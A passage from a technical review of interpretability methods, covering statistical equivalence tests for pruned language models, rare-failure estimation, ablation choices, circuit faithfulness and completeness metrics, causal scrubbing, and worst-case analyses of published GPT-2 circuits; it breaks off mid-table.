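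The number of questions needed to measure the difference in accuracy between the pruned and full models depends on how often only one of them is right. A question scores +1 if only the pruned model gets it right, −1 if only the full model does, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the pruned model's accuracy minus the full model's. If the true difference is zero and only one model is right on a fraction $d$ of questions, each score has a variance of $d$, so the mean of $n$ scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

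To rule out a drop of $m$ with 95% confidence, the observed difference must be at least 1.6449 standard errors above $-m$. Chance will sometimes push the observed difference below zero, but 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.8416 standard errors below. The margin therefore has to be as wide as both distances together:

$$m = (1.6449 + 0.8416)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{(1.6449 + 0.8416)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

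Singh uses this formula with a margin of 2 percentage points ($m = 0.02$) and a disagreement rate of 12% ($d = 0.12$), the median across the 1,707 comparisons. The result is 1,855 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number to 7,420.

The 80% chance of passing that Singh gives for equally accurate models applies only to each one-sided test separately. Each test fails 20% of the time, and the two never fail together here, so the chance of passing both is about 60%. Replacing 0.8416 with 1.2816 raises that chance to 80% but increases the number of questions needed to 2,570. An engineer who only wants to rule out a drop can run one test, which needs 1,855 questions.

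At a given margin, the number of questions a test needs depends on how often the compressed model disagrees with the original, not on how hard the questions are. Singh gets 2,164 questions for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 749 for GPQA, which is harder but produced less disagreement. Both numbers assume that the true difference is zero. If pruning lowers accuracy by 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates the true difference from the margin, so the test needs about four times as many questions.

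Few people seem to do any of this in practice. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance. This does not mean the claims are false, and Singh does not say they are.

Even a proper equivalence test shows only that the removed features don't matter on average. In the example with 1,855 questions, a pruned model can pass while 6% of its answers go from right to wrong and another 6% go from wrong to right. To show that individual answers stay the same, a test has to put an upper limit on how often the pruned and original models disagree.

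### Failures too rare to sample

A failure rate of one in a million is too low for ordinary testing to detect, but it can still matter for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen 2,500 times a day.

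Wu and Hilton tried to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event to occur. They fed random sequences of tokens from several distributions to transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which the true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had found by running each model about four billion times. Their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

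One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then weights them to correct for this. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. Another approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It splits the final activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

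Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and estimates the probability as zero. They propose splitting the event into stages, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method also works on the model's internal activity, and it usually beat the recombination method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method tends to overestimate, which could be preferable if missing a failure is worse than a false alarm.

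These methods could in principle estimate how often a pruned model disagrees with the original, by treating the two models as one system and their disagreement as the rare event. That would be a large extension of the current work, since both papers use very small models and events that involve a single token.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated how likely each of a set of queries was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a scale where extreme values should fall on a roughly straight line, and extended it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true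 value. The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the small set, and they rely on the larger set coming from the same distribution.

Liu and colleagues estimate only the chance of a rare response to one fixed prompt. Their method generates many partial responses, copies those that seem likely to lead to the rare response, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. It would help with a prompt that someone already suspects, but it does not search for prompts on which a model fails.

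### What to report beside the mean

High percentiles show whether a change affects more than a handful of inputs. In the table at the start of this section, the 99th percentile of the loss change would be 1 nat when 100 prompts get worse. But it would be zero when a single prompt gets worse by 5 nats, because one prompt in 1,000 lies beyond the 99th percentile.

Researchers should list the worst inputs as well as the average change in loss. They should also report how many inputs they tested, because the worst input in a larger sample is usually worse. The list can also reveal a pattern. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the ten worst cases for a circuit that predicts who receives an object, and noticed that romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace came up often. They checked this by grouping all their results by the object in the prompt. Reporting results by subgroup can show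 that a small rise in the overall mean comes from a large rise on one kind of input, but only if researchers choose the right groups.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, churn should be reported alongside the change in accuracy, preferably as separate counts of the answers that pruning changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Churn still misses some changes that KL divergence detects, such as one wrong answer replacing another, or the probability of a right answer falling from 95% to 55%.

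Singh also asks researchers to release the result for every test item. This takes little extra work once the test has run, and it lets other people check subgroups that the original researchers did not consider.

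## What experiments test whether removed features are irrelevant?

The standard experiment is the circuit check described earlier, in which researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. If the model's outputs barely change over many prompts, they usually conclude that the ablated components don't matter for the task. This conclusion depends on what they substitute for the ablated components' outputs, which prompts they use and how they measure the change.

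The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with the indirect object, "Mary". The circuit they found for this task consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each kept only at certain tokens. They left the MLPs intact when they tested this circuit, so the tests can show at most that the other attention heads are irrelevant. In initial trials, the model still did the task well when they ablated any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they ablated all the later MLPs together.

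### What replaces the missing signal?

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, chosen at random. These can give opposite results. Take component B from the toy network, which adds 6 on every prompt, and a hypothetical component D, which outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the rest:

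| Ablation | Replacement for B | Replacement for D |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 6 | 10 |
| Resample | 6 | 9 or 11 |

Mean and resample ablation don't change B's value of 6, so they make B look irrelevant. Zero ablation flips the model's answers on ordinary inputs. An engineer who plans to delete B needs the zero-ablation result, unless they replace B with a constant 6.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can both mislead. Suppose D outputs either 9 or 11, and the next component subtracts 10 and squares the result. It gets 1 either way, so the difference doesn't matter, and resampling correctly shows no effect. But mean ablation changes the result to 0, and zero ablation changes it to 100. Either change could damage the final output, because the next component never normally produces these values.

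Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names so that the averages would not include the information that one name appears twice. The averages still included the information that a name should come next, so a head that supplies only this information would look irrelevant.

Resampling can also mislead, because later components may receive a combination of activity that never occurs in normal use. For example, one component's output might come from a prompt about golf while the rest of the network processes a prompt about Michael Jordan. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a similar prompt instead of a random one, which is called counterfactual ablation. But this doesn't remove information that the two prompts share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and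 Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping activity between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that indicate that the answer is a country.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much damage comes from the replacement value rather than from the missing information. They searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the task of Wang and colleagues, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods remove all the component's information about the particular prompt, so the extra damage must come from the replacement values. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that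 a component carried useful information. However, the best constant has the same limitation as the mean, since for B it would be 6.

Researchers disagree about which ablation to use. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* defends resampling, because the usual claim is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer zero ablation because the other replacements often retain traces of the original signal. They report that circuits from earlier work performed almost at random when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

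These circuits could still explain well how the model chooses between two names, since nobody had tested whether they could work alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it only has to pick the right one. Zero ablation is closer to what happens when a model is pruned. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

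Some researchers run the experiment in reverse. They give the model an altered prompt and copy in the circuit's activity from the original prompt to see if the original answer returns. Miller and colleagues note that the copied signal can flow through connections outside the circuit. Getting the original answer back therefore does not show that the rest of the model is irrelevant.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

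Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, and let $F(M)$ be the same difference for the full model $M$. Let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit with a set of components $K$ also ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
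- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of the circuit's other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the full value. But a circuit can be faithful and still omit half of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, and either can produce the answer alone with a logit difference of 3. A circuit containing only the first is perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion detects the omission by removing the same components, $K$, from both the circuit and the full model. If $K$ is the whole first sub-circuit, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0, while the full model still gets 3 from the second.

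Testing every subset is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is far from complete by this test.

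Faithfulness alone would have been a poor way to compare the circuits. A simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison differed from the full model by only 0.1, but removing even random subsets of its components was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The completeness criterion is a stricter test of whether the pruned components are irrelevant. It removes the same part $K$ of the circuit from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, then compares their behaviour. Because $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ differ only in the pruned components, this tests whether those components stay irrelevant when part of the circuit is broken. It does not test whether every combination of them is irrelevant, because they are either all present or all absent.

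Minimality concerns only the components that researchers kept. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$. Other published circuits may be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

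### How a perfect score can hide two failures

A logit difference of 3 could be good for one model and poor for another, so researchers often put faithfulness on a common scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Here are made-up results for two prompts:

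| | Full model | Fully ablated | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1.0 |

On the first prompt, the circuit assigns both names equal probability. On the second, it favours the right name by about 3,000 to 1, compared with 55 to 1 for the full model. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but its average score is perfect. Averaging the distance from 1 would give 0.8 and reveal the mismatch.

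The result can also change depending on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 0.1 and 4, and the circuit's are 1.1 and 3. The circuit recovers 1,100% of the first and 75% of the second, for an average of 588%. If one averages the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 100%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the circuit of Wang and colleagues, who had averaged the logit differences first.

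Miller and colleagues also changed other details of the test. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It generally fell when they used resampled activations instead of the mean, or when they ablated heads at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The original 87% is therefore a result for one version of the test, and the same circuit might have been hard to defend with another.

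The choice of prompts also affects the results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that kept 5% of GPT-2's connections on the indirect-object task. For circuits found with one method, scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42, depending on the kinds of sentence used to find and test each circuit.

### Which change in the output counts?

The same circuit can score well on one of task accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence but poorly on another. This hypothetical example compares three circuits with the full model, which gives "basketball" a probability of 65% on the Jordan prompt. The other tokens have a combined probability of 20% in every case.

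| | "basketball" | "football" | "golf" | Logit difference, "basketball" minus "football" | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65% | 10% | 5% | 1.87 | 0 |
| Narrow lead | 40% | 35% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Golf second | 39% | 6% | 35% | 1.87 | 0.29 |
| Golf first | 26% | 4% | 50% | 1.87 | 0.57 |

The "golf second" circuit passes two of the three tests perfectly because it still ranks the right answer first and preserves the logit difference, even though "golf" has become seven times as likely. Accuracy also doesn't detect the problem with the "narrow lead" circuit, in which a small further change could flip the answer. The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it doesn't detect even the wrong answer in the last row.

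Yu and colleagues argue for measuring accuracy, because outliers can distort an average logit difference and KL divergence penalises a circuit for failing at things unrelated to its task. This is reasonable for testing whether the circuit can do the task. But changes unrelated to the task also matter when testing whether the removed components affect the output.

Accuracy also can't fall much if a model already guesses at random on a test, so every component looks irrelevant when removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure that can still fall. It also recommends comparing each ablated head with random heads and heads from the same layer, on prompts that weren't used to choose the head.

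The choice of measure can change which components seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, MLP activity at the last token of a sentence's subject had a stronger relative effect when measured by probability than by logit difference.

### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation doesn't change the circuit's components, so it can't show whether they do what researchers think they do. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test that too. Researchers first state which components compute what, then replace every activation that should be interchangeable if they are right.

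In one of its examples, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D returns "true" if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number supposedly don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test works roughly as follows:

1. Replace A's output with its output on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
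2. When computing that output, take the second and third numbers from yet another random input, since A should ignore them.
3. Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is above 3.
4. Replace C's output with its output on any random input.
5. Compute D from this mixture, and compare the average performance over many runs with the original.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, mixing up to 51 inputs in a single run. On a scale where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the full hypothesis recovered 72%, and two less specific versions recovered 88% and 84%. In a second model, a simple account of how it continues repeated text recovered 35%. The researchers raised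 this to 86% by adding more pathways to the account.

Causal scrubbing is a demanding test of an explanation, but its result is still an average over prompts. In the toy network, the hypothesis that A, B and C are all irrelevant would nearly pass. Resampling never changes B or C, and it changes A on only about two prompts in 1,000, so the mean KL divergence is about 0.005. But on the 1994 prompt, resampling almost always makes the network give the wrong answer.

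The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the test data. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two explanations that both get a perfect score because their outputs are the same, although their internal steps differ. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later wrote of being "pretty confused" about how to interpret its numbers.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

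A circuit's score depends on how many components it keeps, and researchers can choose a size that looks good. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues instead tests each method for finding circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It uses counterfactual ablation with fixed pairs of prompts and combines the scores in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

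Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, and 0 is the best possible value.

Only CMD helps test whether removed components are irrelevant. A circuit can score above 1, and so raise its CPR, by leaving out components that lower the logit of the right answer. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report CPR values of about 2.5 for GPT-2 small and above 5 for Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task. The components left out of those circuits clearly affected the output, since removing them made the preference for the right answer much stronger.

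CMD depends little on how well small circuits work, because the integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, and circuits with up to 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range. If a method's circuits scored 0 at every tested size up to 1% and 1 at every size from 2% up, its CMD would be about 0.014. That is lower than the CMD of any method Mueller and colleagues tested on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, even though the method's smallest circuits, which are the easiest to read, would recover nothing. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 on that task, about what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the connections.

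CMD also takes the absolute value after combining the prompts, so the earlier circuit with scores of 0.2 and 1.8 would add zero to CMD.

In the same benchmark, ranking connections by the effect of ablating each one separately gave a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, another small model, where a gradient-based ranking got 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the ablation ranking may have done worse on Qwen-2.5 because they used fewer examples for ablation, which is slower, or because single ablations don't predict the effect of removing many connections together. Even the sign of a connection's score can be unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the gradient-based scores on ten resampled datasets and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's connections were positive on some and negative on others.

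*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD also makes a method look worse for correctly identifying components with strong negative effects, because the method adds them to its circuits early, which lowers the circuits' scores.

### What does a pass support?

Each entry in the table below applies only to the inputs, measure and kind of ablation tested. The last two rows cover tests that restore random or deliberately harmful combinations of the removed components. These tests come up again in the section on cancelling components.

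| Test passed | Average irrelevance | Per-input irrelevance | Irrelevance in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating components one at a time, mean change | For each component alone | No | No |
| Faithfulness, mean over prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Circuit completeness | Yes, even with parts of the circuit missing | No | No |
| Minimality | No, it tests the kept components | No | No |
| High CPR | No | No | No |
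| CMD near 0 | Yes, except perhaps for the smallest circuits | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing | Yes, for information that varies between inputs | No | No |
| KL divergence below a tolerance on every tested input | Yes | On the tested inputs | No |
| Formal verification over a region of inputs | Within the region | On every input in the region | No |
| Random partial ablation, mean change | Yes | No | Only on average, for the combinations sampled |
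| Adversarial partial ablation of each tested input | Yes | On the tested inputs | Only for the combinations the search tried |

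## Do published circuits match the full model on every input?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from the full model. The first is Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, the greater-than circuit, is in the same model and completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer model without MLPs and predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

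For each task, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and tested the circuit on all one million pairs. The corrupted prompts supplied the values for resample ablation. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's output on the normal prompt. The "any" rows below show the results, and the "matched" rows come from a second test in which the prompts in each pair were more similar.

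| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the first test, the circuits match the full model poorly on average, not just on their worst inputs. The indirect-object circuit's mean divergence is nearly twice the 2.7 that resulted from cutting an answer's probability from 95% to 5% in the toy network.

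The choice of pairs explains much of this. The original studies used corrupted prompts that were closer to the normal ones. For the indirect-object task, only the names differed, and the object and place stayed the same. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination, so the rest of the model could carry signals about a drink in a garden while the circuit processed a basketball in a house. They defend this by pointing out that the object and place play no part in Wang and colleagues' account of how the model finds the recipient. Their test is a fair challenge to that account, but it is stricter than the one the circuit originally passed.

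With matched pairs, all the means fall, and the worst indirect-object case is 15 times the mean instead of three times. But its mean of 0.59 is still not small, since removing half of B from the toy network gave 0.50 and made its ordinary answers no better than a coin toss. Only one of the three circuits has a small mean KL divergence, and its maximum is also small, so by this measure none of them matches the full model well on average but badly on particular inputs. The indirect-object circuit looked good on average only when measured by mean logit difference, of which it recovered 87%.

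### What do the worst inputs have in common?

Six of the ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit in the first test involve a kiss or a necklace, and four involve a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts but become active when romantic objects appear. If so, a ranking based on prompts about computers and snacks would put these components near the bottom, even though they affect the model's output when a prompt mentions a kiss.

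The list is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It contains only six different normal prompts. One of them, about a kiss, appears four times, and three of the six are about a basketball. In every pair, the normal prompt has a man giving something to a woman and the corrupted prompt names only men, so gender could explain the list as well as romance could. In eight pairs, the circuit's top answer is "them", which would be a natural way to end the corrupted prompt.

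For the other two pairs, the paper lists the right name as the circuit's most likely token but reports divergences above 13. The most likely of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, which should keep the divergence below about 11. Either the divergences or the listed outputs must be wrong.

The matched pairs support the hypothesis better. Seven of the ten worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. The eight objects are equally common, so two or three would be expected by chance. The ten prompts are all different, the recipients include men and women, and the circuit outputs the giver's name instead of the recipient's every time. However, all ten contain the words "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording may matter too.

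These pairs also narrow down what the circuit could be missing. The corrupted prompt now mentions the same kiss, so a component that only signals "kiss" should have nearly the same output on both prompts, and swapping those outputs should change little. The missing information must therefore depend on the names as well.

A researcher could test the hypothesis by comparing prompts that differ only in the object and looking for components outside the circuit that are nearly inactive for "computer" but active for "kiss". If the hypothesis is right, ablating these components in the full model should change the output on the "kiss" prompts but not on the others. Adding them to the circuit should repair its failures, including on romantic objects not used in the search. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso leave the mechanism to future work. Without these tests, it remains possible that the missing components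 are always active and the circuit's preference for the right name is weaker on the prompts where it fails.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which does not appear in the normal prompt. Something outside the circuit can therefore push strongly towards "file" when it carries the signal from the corrupted prompt, but this does not show that it contributes anything on the normal prompt. With matched pairs, the circuit usually names a parameter of the right function, but often one that the documentation has already described.

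### Why does the greater-than circuit do better?

In the first test, the greater-than circuit did worst when the normal prompt had a late year, such as 1694, and the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01. Only five endings are possible after 94, compared with 98 after 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the possible endings, a circuit that followed the corrupted year would have a divergence of ln(98/5), or about 3. Real outputs are less even, and some of the measured values exceed 3. But a wrong name can produce a much larger divergence than a wrong year, because the full model puts nearly all its probability on one name. The greater-than circuit's better score is therefore partly due to the task.

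The circuit itself also seems good. Under the same assumption, a circuit that ignored the year would have a mean divergence of about 1 across all possible years, compared with 0.08 for this circuit with matched pairs. Even in the ten worst cases of the first test, its top answer was the same as the full model's.

Still, on some prompts the circuit mostly loses the full model's apparent tendency to favour round numbers. In the ten worst-matched pairs, every year in the normal prompt ends in 20 or 80. After 1520, the full model's top three endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 22 and 23. All six endings give later years, so a test of accuracy would not detect the difference.

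### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

A circuit can agree with the full model on almost every prompt and still fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared which of two names GPT-2 small and each circuit preferred on indirect-object prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Circuits from three automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.1% of its right answers and 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones.

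In this case, high average agreement with the full model hides a circuit's failures on particular inputs. The model made only 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 prompts, so failing to reproduce 85% of them lowers the circuit's overall agreement by less than one percentage point.

Mistakes tend to have narrow margins, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers that had equally narrow margins. This reduced several of the gaps they had found on science questions. For one circuit in a Llama model, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% agreement on mistakes. But in every indirect-object test, the circuits still did worse on mistakes.

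They then searched the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had left out for ones that would reproduce more of the mistakes if restored. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the prompt. On the 26,000 prompts, which they had kept out of the search, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes instead of 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 points. Adding comparable random heads did worse, as did biasing the output. In one example, the restored heads changed where later heads attended, and the circuit's answer changed from "Sara" to "Courtney", matching the full model.

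Some of the omitted heads therefore help decide the answer on a small share of prompts, although restoring them hardly changes the answers on the rest. They may still be active on those other prompts, because the test only records which name the model ranks first. If one circuit includes a feature that another omits, comparing the two on the model's mistakes could reveal an effect that isn't visible in their overall scores.

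### Circuits for different kinds of prompt

A feature that one circuit leaves out may be needed for a different kind of prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt by finding the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. The circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M, on details of wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a similar split in GPT-2 between prompts with two people and prompts with three.

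If a feature matters only when the recipient's name comes first, a search over mixed prompts could keep or drop it depending on how many of the prompts have that order.

Two circuits can include the same head but use different features, so comparing lists of heads can miss differences between them. Franco and colleagues found that the same heads received different signals in different groups, and that prompts in different languages shared heads but often not signals.

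### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Circuits can also differ for no meaningful reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The researchers ran an automated search three times on each of five sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits across the models. Four of the sets used tokens of different frequencies, from rare to common.

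In the largest model, two circuits from the same set shared on average 39% of the connections that appeared in either one, and circuits from different sets shared 37%. When the researchers added the connections specific to one set to those common to all five, accuracy on the other sets improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that set, so these connections do not appear to be specialised for rare or common words. Connections selected for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits, except in the smallest model.

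The method can detect real specialisation. The researchers also trained small models to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In these models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

If a search includes a connection for one set of prompts and omits it for another, the difference may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice between alternatives. Testing each circuit on the other set's prompts helps to show whether it does, but average scores are not enough, because two circuits can have similar averages and still fail on different prompts. In all but the smallest model, one circuit was right and the other wrong on 7% to 22% of examples. The largest model's circuits were right 88% of the time on average, and two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would differ on 21% of examples.

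### Keeping components or keeping connections

A circuit's score can also depend on connections outside the circuit. In many tests, researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this with a stricter test that keeps only the selected connections. For the connections common to all five sets in the largest model, accuracy was about 97% on the looser test and 12% on the stricter one.

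The circuit leaves out a feature that acts through one of the unselected connections, but the looser test leaves it in, so a high score on that test is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant. Miller and colleagues found with the indirect-object circuit that the looser test does not always give the higher score.

### Different circuits with perfect scores

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differed from one another by repeating their search with a penalty for reusing the connections of a circuit they had already found. In GPT-2, this produced two indirect-object circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with everything else set to zero. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

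They conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. If the two circuits were independent, removing one would leave the other to do the task. But removing either one lowers the full model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though most of the other circuit remains. Either the connections the circuits share are crucial or the rest of the model interferes.

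The test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank the right name above the other one. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's whole output distribution. A feature that seems optional for choosing a name may therefore be harder to leave out if the rest of the output matters.

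One circuit with only three connections chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that lowers the logits of names. Without any signal to direct its attention, the head probably attends to all the tokens equally, so it lowers the logit of the giver's name more than the other name's because the giver's name appears twice.

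Removing any one of these three connections from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Testing them one at a time would therefore make all three look irrelevant. It is unclear why removing a second connection lowers accuracy so much more, since the three form a chain that removing one already breaks.

Different methods seem to agree more about heads than about connections. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports seven heads specific to the indirect-object task, six of which are in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. That circuit contains 18% of the model's heads, so only one or two of the seven would be in it by chance. A head that several methods leave out is therefore a better candidate for removal than a connection that a single search dropped.

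## Can components look removable because they cancel or replace each other?

Components can look removable because they cancel or replace each other. In GPT-2's three-connection circuit from the previous section, each connection looked removable until a second one was also removed. The effect of removing two components together cannot be inferred from the effects of removing each one alone.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways two components can jointly affect a later one: AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built each gate in a tiny transformer with two attention heads that always output the same numbers. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate returns $\max(0, x-1)$, the OR gate returns $1-\max(0, 1-x)$, and the ADDER gate returns $x$. The table shows what each gate returns under zero ablation. The last row adds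 a cancelling pair, like B and C in the toy network.

| Pair | Outputs of the heads | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR gate | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
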